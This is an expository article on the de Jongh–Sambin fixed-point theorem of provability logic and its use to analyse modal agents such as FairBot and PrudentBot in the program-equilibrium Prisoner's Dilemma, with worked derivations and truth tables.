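|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ |
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ |
| p ↔ ¬□□p | false | false | true | ¬□□⊥ |

We only need to compute the value of p at finitely many worlds. On the chain, □D is true at world m + 1 exactly if □D and D are both true at world m, so the values at one world determine those at the next. If two consecutive worlds agree on all boxed subformulas of A(p), these values stay the same at all later worlds. All boxed subformulas are true at world 0, and one that becomes false stays false. So if A(p) has n boxed subformulas, their values can change at most n times, and the value of p is constant from world n on.

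If p is the only letter in the equation, this is a complete method. Some closed formula B has the values we computed, so B ↔ A(B) is valid on the chain, and GL proves every closed formula that is valid there. The online encyclopedia Arbital presents this method with similar tables in *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*. Smorynski recalls finding a simple procedure for this one-letter case before de Jongh proved the full theorem.

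### Uniqueness as a theorem of GL

The argument for uniqueness works on every frame for GL. Suppose that two solutions differ somewhere. Since there are no infinite paths, there is a world w where they differ, but they agree at every world that w sees. Then A has the same value at w for both solutions. But each solution has the same value as A at w, so they also agree at w, which is a contradiction.

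To express this in GL, we write □⁺A for A ∧ □A. If p is modalized in A(p), GL proves

□⁺(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ □⁺(p′ ↔ A(p′)) → (p ↔ p′).

Assuming the two equations without the boxes is not enough, because they could then hold at one world and fail at the worlds it sees. Take p ↔ □p on the chain, and let p be true everywhere and p′ false everywhere. Both equations are true at world 1, since □p′ is false there, but p and p′ differ. The boxed assumption rules out this case because the equation for p′ fails at world 0, where □p′ is true.

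The proof in GL is short. Let E be the formula p ↔ p′, and let U be the conjunction of the two equations without boxes.

1. □E → (A(p) ↔ A(p′)), because p is modalized in A(p).
2. U → (□E → E), from line 1, since U lets us replace A(p) with p and A(p′) with p′.
3. □U → □(□E → E), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. □U → □E, from line 3 by the Löb axiom.
5. U ∧ □U → E, from lines 2 and 4.

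Existence follows from uniqueness by Beth's definability theorem, which holds for first-order logic and also for GL. By this theorem, if some conditions determine p uniquely, then an explicit formula defines p under those conditions. Smorynski suggested this route to de Jongh, who replied that no one had proved Beth's theorem for GL. Smorynski later proved it. Van Benthem calls the resulting proof "pleasantly non-constructive" and notes that Maksimova conversely derived Beth's theorem from the fixed-point theorem.

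### An algorithm for any equation

When a formula contains letters besides p, the chain is no longer enough, but several algorithms handle this case. The following one comes from Reidhaar-Olson's *A new proof of the fixed-point theorem of provability logic* (1990). In another message from the same thread (2012), Sambin recalls that George Boolos, Reidhaar-Olson's teacher, found her proof clearer than Sambin's.

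1. Write A(p) as B(□D₁(p), ..., □Dₖ(p)), so that every occurrence of p lies in one of the k boxed parts. Other letters can occur anywhere.
2. For each i from 1 to k, replace the i-th boxed part with ⊤. The resulting formula Aᵢ(p) has only k − 1 boxed parts that contain p.
3. Solve each equation p ↔ Aᵢ(p) by the same method, and call the solution Hᵢ. A formula without p is its own solution.
4. The solution of the original equation is H = B(□D₁(H₁), ..., □Dₖ(Hₖ)).

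If A(p) is a single boxed formula □D(p), step 2 leaves only ⊤, so the solution is □D(⊤). For example, p ↔ □(p → q) has the solution □(⊤ → q), which simplifies to □q.

An equation with two boxed parts is p ↔ □(p → q) ∧ ¬□p.

- Replacing □(p → q) with ⊤ leaves p ↔ ¬□p, so H₁ is ¬□⊥.
- Replacing □p with ⊤ makes the right-hand side a contradiction, so H₂ is ⊥.
- Putting H₁ into the first boxed part and H₂ into the second gives □(¬□⊥ → q) ∧ ¬□⊥.

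In arithmetic, p is a sentence equivalent to "PA proves that p implies q, but PA does not prove p". The solution, which does not mention p, is "PA+1 proves q, and PA is consistent".

To see why the algorithm works, take any finite tree with any values for the other letters, and compute the values of p from the end worlds back to the root. We show that □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) and □Dᵢ(p) have the same value at every world w.

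- **□Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is true at w.** Then it is true at every world that w sees. At w and all these worlds, it makes no difference whether we write □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) or ⊤, so Hᵢ satisfies the original equation there. By uniqueness, Hᵢ agrees with p at all of them, and □Dᵢ(p) is true at w.
- **□Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false at w.** Then there is a world u, either w itself or a world that w sees, where □Dᵢ(Hᵢ) is false but which sees only worlds where it is true. By the first case, Hᵢ agrees with p at every world that u sees, so □Dᵢ(p) is also false at u. Since w sees every world that u sees, □Dᵢ(p) is false at w.

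H therefore has the same truth value as A(p), and so as p, at every world. This means H ↔ A(H) holds on every finite tree, so GL proves it by Segerberg's theorem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the algorithm very efficient, although k boxed parts can produce up to 2ᵏ different equations, one for each set of parts that we replace with ⊤. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) derives the fixed-point theorem from a sequent calculus for GL, as part of a formalization in the Lean proof assistant.

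The proof relies on two properties of the box. The value of □D at a world depends only on the values of D at the worlds accessible from it, and if □D is true at a world, it is also true at every world accessible from that one. The first property alone ensures that each equation determines a unique set of worlds, but not that a formula defines this set. Van Benthem reports de Jongh's example of the operator "at most of the accessible worlds", which has only the first property. On the chain, the equation "p is true exactly if p is false at most of the accessible worlds" makes p true at the odd numbers, but no formula built with this operator defines the odd numbers.

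### What the solutions mean in arithmetic

For p ↔ □p, the solution is ⊤, and GL proves ⊤ ↔ □⊤ by necessitation. This is Löb's answer to Henkin.

The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥. It satisfies the equation because □⊥ and □¬□⊥ are equivalent, as we saw on the chain. PA therefore proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

The equation p ↔ □¬p describes a sentence equivalent to its own refutability. Kumasaka and Kurahashi call it a Gödel sentence, but note that some logicians call it a Jeroslow sentence. Its negation satisfies Gödel's equation, whose solution is ¬□⊥, so the solution here is □⊥. This sentence is false because PA is consistent, but PA cannot refute it because doing so would prove PA's own consistency.

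To check that □q solves p ↔ □(p → q), we need to show □q ↔ □(□q → q). The right-to-left direction is the Löb axiom, and the left-to-right direction holds because q implies □q → q. So if a sentence is equivalent to "PA proves that this sentence implies q", it is equivalent to "PA proves q".

The sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem satisfies a similar equation, L ↔ (□L → A). The algorithm replaces □L with ⊤, which reduces the right side to A, and then substitutes A for L inside the original box. L is therefore equivalent to □A → A, the reflection formula for A. Löb's theorem for A means that if PA proves L, it also proves A.

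### Why p must be inside a box

Every formula solves p ↔ p, and no formula solves p ↔ ¬p, because the two sides of p ↔ ¬p have opposite values at every world. In both cases, the value of the right-hand side at a world depends on p at that same world, so we cannot compute p from worlds we have already evaluated.

In the equation p ↔ (p ∧ □p), p occurs on the right both inside and outside □. At world 0 of the chain, □p is true, so p can be true or false. If we make p false there, □p is false at all higher worlds, and so is p. If we make p true, we have the same choice at world 1. The solutions on the chain are therefore ⊤ and □ⁿ⊥ for every n.

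Modalization is sufficient but not necessary for a solution to exist. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) cites a theorem by Albert Visser that a fixed point exists whenever every occurrence of p outside a box is positive, meaning roughly that it lies under an even number of negations. This covers p ↔ p and p ↔ (p ∧ □p), but not p ↔ ¬p. The first two have more than one solution, so the weaker condition does not guarantee uniqueness.

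### Several equations at once

The theorem extends to systems of equations p₁ ↔ A₁(p₁, ..., pₙ), ..., pₙ ↔ Aₙ(p₁, ..., pₙ), where every letter pⱼ is modalized in every Aᵢ. We solve them by elimination, as in school algebra. We first solve the equation for p₁, treating the other letters as given, and substitute the solution into the remaining equations. This leaves n − 1 equations in n − 1 letters. These letters are still modalized because, as Barasz and colleagues point out, a letter that is modalized in A₁ is also modalized in the solution for p₁. We repeat this until we have solved for the last letter, then substitute its solution back into the earlier ones.

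For example, let p be equivalent to the provability of q, and q to the unprovability of p:

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p.

Substituting □q for p in the second equation gives q ↔ ¬□□q, which has the solution ¬□□⊥ by the table above. Then p is □¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥. In arithmetic, q is the true statement that PA+1 is consistent, and p is the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

We can also compute p and q together on the chain, because their values at the smaller worlds determine both values at each world. This shows that the whole system has a unique solution, and the proof in GL works as before if E is the conjunction of all the equivalences pᵢ ↔ pᵢ′. If two programs act on what they can prove about each other, their moves satisfy a system of this kind.

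Per Lindström proved the theorem for a single equation by using systems of equations, a method Kurahashi and Okawa (2018) describe in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability*. To solve p ↔ B(□C₁(p), ..., □Cₖ(p)), we introduce a letter rᵢ for each boxed part and solve the system rᵢ ↔ □Cᵢ(B(r₁, ..., rₖ)). Every right-hand side starts with a box, so elimination and the rule that □D(⊤) solves p ↔ □D(p) are enough. If R₁, ..., Rₖ are the solutions, B(R₁, ..., Rₖ) solves the original equation. Kurahashi and Okawa adapt this method to weaker logics that replace the Löb axiom with □(□ⁿA → A) → □A for some n ≥ 2. Sacchetti had shown that fixed points exist in these logics but left open whether this could be proved constructively.

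### From formulas to sentences of PA

The solutions so far are modal formulas, but the diagonal lemma produces sentences of arithmetic, which need not correspond to any modal formula. Barasz and colleagues show that uniqueness also holds for these sentences. If PA proves both S ↔ A(S) and S′ ↔ A(S′) for arithmetical sentences S and S′, then PA proves S ↔ S′. A can also contain other arithmetical sentences, as long as they are the same in both equivalences.

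The proof applies the uniqueness theorem to S and S′. Since every theorem of GL is a theorem of PA under any arithmetical reading, PA proves

□⁺(S ↔ A(S)) ∧ □⁺(S′ ↔ A(S′)) → (S ↔ S′).

By assumption, PA proves the two equivalences, and by the first derivability condition it also proves that they are provable. So PA proves S ↔ S′.

PA must prove the fixed-point equivalences; their truth is not enough. For example, "0 = 1 if and only if PA proves 0 = 1" is true, because 0 = 1 is false and unprovable. But PA cannot prove this equivalence, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. So 0 = 1 is not a solution of p ↔ □p, and it is not equivalent to the actual solution, ⊤.

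If B is the modal solution and S is any sentence for which PA proves S ↔ A(S), then PA proves that S is equivalent to the reading of B. So all Gödel sentences for a given provability predicate are equivalent to the same consistency statement.

### In what sense self-reference is dispensable

The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that self-reference is "not really necessary". For any equation in which p is modalized, we can write down a solution without using the diagonal lemma. For example, the consistency statement ¬□⊥ can replace Gödel's sentence.

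But the theorem depends on the Löb axiom. *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) points out that, conversely, Löb's proof that PA satisfies this axiom derives it from the existence of fixed points, such as the self-referential sentence L. Suppose we add to K4 a formula L with L ↔ (□L → A). The first six lines of Löb's proof then give □L → □A. Together with this, the reflection formula □A → A implies □L → A, and hence L. By necessitation and distribution, □(□A → A) implies □L, and so □A, which is the Löb axiom for A. Over K4, then, the Löb axiom is equivalent to the assumption that these equations have solutions.

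This equivalence depends on the connectives of ordinary logic. Kumasaka and Kurahashi study structures that have only an ordering for derivability and operations for provability and refutability. One of these structures has four elements, two of which are equal to their own refutability. Another structure also has conjunction and satisfies an abstract form of Löb's theorem, but none of its elements is equal to its own refutability.

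Adding quantifiers can also leave equations without solutions. According to *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019), Montagna showed that the fixed-point theorem fails for the predicate version of GL.

The theorem does not cover self-referential sentences of arithmetic that compare proofs. Rosser's sentence R, for example, is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller number". The box can express that a proof exists, but not which of two proofs has the smaller number. According to Smorynski, David Guaspari and Solovay found that uniqueness can fail for such sentences, so two sentences may satisfy Rosser's equivalence without being provably equivalent.

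## Modal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets one point more by defecting than by cooperating. So two players who each maximize their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) shows that the argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs.

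Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be fully rational should cooperate, because they will reason alike and so make the same move. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". The usual reply is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each still does better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues avoid this dispute by making the stronger assumption that each player is a program that can read the other's source code before it moves.

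### Program equilibrium

In this version of the game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and outputs C or D. The two outputs determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalizing it in 2004. R. Preston McAfee had described the same solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1984.

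That solution, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, is a program that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A program can refer to its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs what the diagonal lemma does for sentences. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot faces a defector and gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

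*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) extended the construction to any finite game. To reach a chosen combination of strategies, which may be randomized, the players all submit the same program, which contains each player's part in the plan and a list of punishments. If all the programs match, each carries out its part. If one differs, the others play the strategies that hold that player's payoff as low as possible. No one gains by deviating as long as the plan gives each player at least the payoff that this punishment allows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the punishment payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation meets the condition. A plan in which each player cooperates with probability ½ and expects a payoff of only 2 also meets it, so mutual cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria.

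CliqueBot's cooperation is also brittle, because any difference in the programs' text destroys it. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee gave a formula of recursion theory. The two programs implement the same idea but would defect against each other. A list of acceptable opponents helps only if the programmers have anticipated one another.

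A program could instead predict its opponent's move by running the opponent's code against its own. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever moves.

Defining the moves by conditions on each other causes a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers transparent players, who can see each other's strategies. If one player's strategy is "do the same as the other" and the other's is "do the opposite", no pair of moves satisfies both. If both strategies are "do the same as the other", two pairs of moves satisfy them, and nothing determines which one they make. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* concludes that complete transparency of decision procedures is logically inconsistent. The two cases give the equations p ↔ ¬p and p ↔ p again. The first has no solution and the second has more than one, because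 p does not occur inside a box. Letting each move depend on what PA can prove about the other solves the problem.

### FairBot

To reason in PA about programs, Barasz and colleagues treat an agent as an arithmetical formula X with one free variable. X(Y) is the sentence formed by substituting the Gödel number of Y, its "source code", for that variable. X cooperates with Y if X(Y) is true and defects if it is false. The simplest agents are CooperateBot (CB), which always cooperates, and DefectBot (DB), which always defects.

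FairBot (FB) cooperates with an opponent exactly if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. For every agent X, PA therefore proves

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).

No algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence, so FairBot is an idealization. Limiting the length of the proofs it searches for makes it an ordinary program.

FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, and since PA is sound, X then does cooperate. FairBot therefore defects against DefectBot, and it cooperates with CooperateBot because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is trivial.

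When FairBot plays against itself, its definition becomes FB(FB) ↔ □FB(FB). So FB(FB) is a Henkin sentence, one equivalent to its own provability, and PA proves it by Löb's theorem. FairBot therefore cooperates with itself.

This argument seems to depend on the two players being the same program, but it does not. Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two FairBots whose authors wrote them differently, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and B the sentence that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁. Then PA proves each of these lines:

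1. □B → A and □A → B, by the definitions of the two programs.
2. □A ∧ □B → A ∧ B, from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B, because a proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each part.
4. □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B, from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call this pattern, in which each sentence follows from the provability of the other, a Löbian circle. They credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. According to LaVictoire, a coauthor, their paper grew out of an April 2013 workshop and earlier discussions of decision theory on the forum LessWrong.

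### Why the FairBots don't both defect

The derivation above shows that PA proves both FairBots cooperate, which rules out mutual defection. Mutual defection would fit their definitions if PA had no proof that either of them cooperates, but whether PA has such a proof is a fact of arithmetic that we cannot choose.

Cooperation and defection are not symmetric for FairBot, because it needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. Löb's theorem leads two FairBots to cooperate because cooperation is the move that requires a proof. If defection requires the proof instead, the same argument leads to mutual defection. Consider two programs that each defect if PA proves that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise. Every line of the derivation still holds with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so PA proves that both programs defect.

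The two FairBots can search for proofs in different theories and still cooperate. Suppose FB₁ uses a theory T₁ and FB₂ a theory T₂, and both contain the axioms of PA. If PA proves B, then so does T₁, and FB₁ cooperates. Likewise, if PA proves A, then FB₂ cooperates. PA proves both implications, so line 1 still holds, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged if □ means provability in PA.

Barasz and colleagues note that this works even if the two theories contradict each other, as PA+1 and PA with the false axiom □⊥ do. But a FairBot that uses the false axiom is no longer safe. An opponent that cooperates exactly if PA is inconsistent will defect, but PA with □⊥ proves that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0. FairBots need only a shared core of provable facts to cooperate with each other. To be unexploitable, a FairBot also needs a theory that proves no falsehoods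 about its opponents' moves.

### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, which would have cooperated anyway. By defecting it would have got 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot (PB), which cooperates with X exactly if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The second condition excludes opponents that cooperate unconditionally. "PA+1 proves A" is □(¬□⊥ → A), so the definition is

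PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates.

Against CooperateBot, the second condition fails. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1 is sound, so it does not prove otherwise. PrudentBot therefore defects.

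To find out what PrudentBot does against FairBot, we first need FairBot's move against DefectBot. By definition, FB(DB) is equivalent to □DB(FB). PA refutes DB(FB), so FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. PA cannot refute □⊥, but PA+1 can, because ¬□⊥ is one of its axioms. PA+1 therefore proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and by the first derivability condition PA can verify that it does. So PA proves that PrudentBot's second condition holds, and we are left with

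PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) and FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB).

This is a Löbian circle, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate.

When PrudentBot plays a copy of itself, its second condition is that PA+1 proves ¬PB(DB), meaning that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves DB(PB). Since PA refutes DB(PB), PB(DB) implies □⊥. PA+1 refutes □⊥, so it proves ¬PB(DB). The second condition again provably holds, which leaves PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB). By Löb's theorem, PrudentBot cooperates with itself.

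Both of these arguments use the extra axiom of PA+1. If PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA, its second condition against a copy of itself or against FairBot would require PA to prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. PA does not prove this, so this version of PrudentBot would defect against both.

The table shows the row player's payoff in each match.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
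|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does as well as any program can against every opponent here except CliqueBot. FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable, so no program can get more than 3 against either of them. Any pairing of the two, including each with itself, is therefore a program equilibrium.

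PrudentBot misses some opportunities to cooperate, for example with a FairBot modified to search for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. The modified FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly if PA+1 is inconsistent. Proving that it defects therefore requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do. PrudentBot's second condition fails, so PrudentBot defects. The modified FairBot cannot prove that PrudentBot cooperates, since this is false, so it also defects and both get 1. The original FairBot would have got 3 against the modified FairBot.

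We can fix this case by using PA+2 in PrudentBot's second condition. Barasz and colleagues point out that a much stronger theory in that condition would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it exploitable. But whichever theory we choose, a FairBot that uses a still stronger one will fail the condition.

### Modal agents and their rank

The formulas that define FairBot and PrudentBot mention only the opponent's moves, and only inside boxes. Barasz and colleagues generalize this as follows. An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, ..., Yₙ of rank less than k and a formula φ, with all its letters inside boxes, such that for every agent Z, PA proves

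X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), ..., Z(Yₙ)).

So the move of a modal agent depends on what PA can prove about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler agents. An agent of rank 0 uses no third parties. If p stands for the opponent's move against the agent and q for its move against DefectBot, the four agents have these formulas:

| Agent | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
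| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

The definition could also allow an agent to refer to what PA proves about its own move. This would add nothing, because the fixed-point theorem lets us eliminate the reference. Slepnev's programs refer to their own moves in this way. In *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a program cooperates if it finds a proof that its move will be the same as its opponent's. According to *AI cooperation in practice*, this formalizes a strategy proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which until then worked only by "reasoning from symmetry" between identical programs.

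Let a mean that the program cooperates, and p that its opponent does. If we ignore limits on proof length, the program's rule is a ↔ □(a ↔ p). The algorithm for fixed points replaces the a inside the box with ⊤, which gives □(⊤ ↔ p). This simplifies to □p, which is FairBot's formula. So a program that looks for a proof that the two moves match behaves the same as one that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates.

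### Why every match has a definite result

When two modal agents X and Y play each other, their definitions give two equations. X(Y) is equivalent to a formula about Y(X) and Y's moves against X's third parties, and Y(X) is equivalent to a similar formula with the roles reversed. The matches with third parties involve agents of lower rank, so we can solve these matches first and substitute the results. This leaves two equations in two letters, with both letters inside boxes.

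The equations have a solution in closed formulas by the fixed-point theorem. Fixed points are unique in arithmetic, so PA proves that X(Y) and Y(X) are equivalent to the readings of these formulas. The moves therefore depend only on the agents' modal formulas, not on how the agents are coded. Each closed formula is decided by some theory PA+n, so we can also compute the moves by working through the worlds of the chain.

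This resolves the difficulty with transparent players. Suppose FairBot meets an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates. These are the provability versions of "do the same" and "do the opposite". Let p be FairBot's move and q its opponent's:

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p.

As we saw when solving systems of equations, p is equivalent to □⊥ and q to ¬□□⊥, so FairBot defects and gets 4, while its opponent cooperates and gets 0. Both agents are following their rules. The opponent cooperates because PA has no proof that FairBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that the opponent cooperates either, since that would amount to proving the consistency of PA+1, so FairBot defects. Without the boxes, the two rules would contradict each other, because FairBot would have to make the same move as its opponent and the opponent would have to make the opposite move.

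The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an earlier solution by Nigel Howard (not the Howard who introduced program equilibrium). He arranged games in levels, so that a player could condition only on the moves available at the level below. If the ordinary game is the first level, mutual cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at the third. A modal agent's rank similarly restricts which third parties it may consult. But two modal agents can refer to each other directly, whatever their ranks, because the boxes already prevent a contradiction.

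### What modal agents cannot distinguish

Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move against it. A modal agent X makes the same move against any two behaviourally equivalent opponents Y and Y′. This is because PA proves that Y and Y′ make the same moves against X and against X's third parties, so replacing Y's moves with those of Y′ in the formula for X gives a provably equivalent sentence.

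CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a rewritten version that behaves identically. A modal agent's move cannot depend on how its opponent's code is written, so modal agents that cooperate with each other still do so if one is rewritten in another programming language.

PrudentBot's definition refers to DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that no agent of rank 0 can do the same job, because if FairBot cooperates with a rank-0 agent X, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot.

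To see this, let φ(p) be the formula for X, where p stands for the opponent's cooperation with X. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA proves X(FB), so it also proves □X(FB), which is equivalent to FB(X). PA also proves CB(X), since CooperateBot always cooperates. So p is provably equivalent to ⊤ in both matches, and PA proves that X(FB) and X(CB) are both equivalent to φ(⊤). Since PA proves X(FB), it also proves X(CB).

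An agent that considers only how its opponent plays against it cannot both get FairBot to cooperate and exploit CooperateBot. If FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, it differs from CooperateBot only in how it plays against other agents. PrudentBot can distinguish the two because it also considers how they play against DefectBot.

### Should an agent exploit unconditional cooperators?

Barasz and colleagues anticipate the objection that FairBot is right to cooperate with CooperateBot, since perhaps an agent ought to cooperate with opponents that trust it blindly. They reply that this treats CooperateBot too much like a person, and that in many real situations we defect without hesitation against something in CooperateBot's position.

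Their example, which they admit is facetious, is the common cold. You have a cold and would prefer to stay at home to avoid infecting anyone. The virus could mutate and make you sick enough to go to hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot. Cooperating would mean going out and infecting your friends to repay the virus for not making you sicker, and hardly anyone would feel obliged to do that.

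They acknowledge that a virus might be worth negotiating with if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutated accordingly. They also note that if you cared about viruses as much as about your friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The payoffs in the table already include whatever a player cares about, which answers most of the objection. Someone who would regret exploiting a trusting opponent does not value that outcome at 4. The remaining choice between PrudentBot and FairBot is practical and depends on the likely opponents. PrudentBot scores one point more than FairBot against CooperateBot and two points fewer against the FairBot that uses PA+1.

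Another argument for cooperating with CooperateBot is more tempting, but it fails because a proof that two moves match does not show that one depends on the other. The argument is that if you can prove your opponent's move will match yours, you should cooperate, since mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. Slepnev's programs follow this rule, and because they behave like FairBot, they cooperate with CooperateBot. But the moves match only because the program cooperates. CooperateBot would have cooperated even if the program had defected.

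### The limits of the model

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The most artificial assumption is that the programs exchange source code with perfect reliability. A player who could show FairBot the code of CooperateBot and then run DefectBot would get 4, and FairBot would get 0. Even with a limit on proof length, the programs might take intractably long to run.

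LaVictoire and colleagues defend the assumption that agents have full access to each other's source code as a limiting case, since players normally know something about one another beyond the rules of the game. They concede that such access would be unusual even among artificial agents. More realistic agents might have only probabilistic beliefs about each other's algorithms and combine deduction with induction. The results may extend to these agents to the extent that deduction remains important in their reasoning.

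People can sometimes read each other's intentions, but both papers describe this as only very slightly analogous to reading source code. Governments and corporations may be closer to the model, though the papers do not treat applying the theorems to them as straightforward either. The papers claim to show only that a decision theory that handles such cases is possible, not that it is practical.

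## Computing what two modal agents do

We can work out by hand what two modal agents do against each other, even though no algorithm can carry out FairBot's search against every possible opponent, because provability in PA is undecidable. The two agents' definitions form a system of equations with every letter inside a box. Such a system has exactly one solution on the chain, the frame with worlds 0, 1, 2, ... in which each world sees exactly the smaller numbers.

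*From halting oracles to modal logic* describes how to translate a program into a modal formula. The program has access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever stops. It can therefore find out whether PA proves a sentence by asking the oracle whether a search for a proof of that sentence would ever stop. PA proves from the source code that the program's output satisfies a fully modalized equation. A closed formula satisfies the same equation, so PA proves that the output is equivalent to this formula. The last step is to find out whether the formula is true.

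### Filling in the worlds

The procedure for agents X and Y has five steps.

1. List X, Y, the third parties that their formulas mention, the third parties of those agents, and so on. The list is finite.
2. Write an equation for every match between agents on the list that affects X(Y) or Y(X).
3. At world 0, mark every boxed formula as true, including boxes nested inside other boxes. Compute the moves from these values.
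4. At each later world, mark □D as true if □D and D were both true at the world before. Compute the moves again.
5. Stop when two consecutive worlds agree on every boxed formula. The moves at those worlds are the moves that X and Y make.

Take PrudentBot against CooperateBot. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot's moves are all ⊤, so the equation becomes

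PB(CB) ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥).

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊤ | true | true | true | true |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □(¬□⊥ → ⊥) | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot's move | C | C | D | D |

At world 0, □⊥ is true, so the implication ¬□⊥ → ⊥ is also true, and its box is still true at world 1. The implication is false at world 1, so its box is false from world 2 on. Worlds 2 and 3 agree in every row, so we stop there and conclude that PrudentBot defects.

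Barasz and colleagues substitute Y's formula into X's to get a single equation for X(Y), rather than solving the two equations together. Arbital's *Modal combat* uses this substitution for FairBot against the agent that cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot cooperates. It obtains a formula equivalent to ¬□□⊥ for the second agent's move and calls that formula arithmetically false. This is a slip, because the formula is true from world 2 on and the second agent therefore cooperates. Arbital's conclusion that FairBot defects is still correct.

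Another way to use possible worlds is to assume that an agent defects and look for a contradiction. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* does this and compares the models to the rows of a truth table. For two ordinary FairBots, its proof needs an added self-referential Löb sentence and goes four worlds deep. Working upwards from world 0 settles the same match in two columns. This method doesn't need the extra sentence because the chain has a lowest world to start from.

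### Why it is safe to stop

The stopping rule for a single fixed-point equation also works for a system of equations. The truth values of the boxed formulas at one world determine the moves there and the truth values of the boxed formulas at the next world, so if no boxed formula changes value from one world to the next, nothing changes after that. Each boxed formula can change only once, from true to false. With n boxed formulas, the moves are therefore constant from world n on, if not earlier.

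*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that a modal agent changes its move only finitely often along the chain, even if its opponent changes its move at every world. This is because the agent's formula contains only finitely many boxes, and each can change its value only once.

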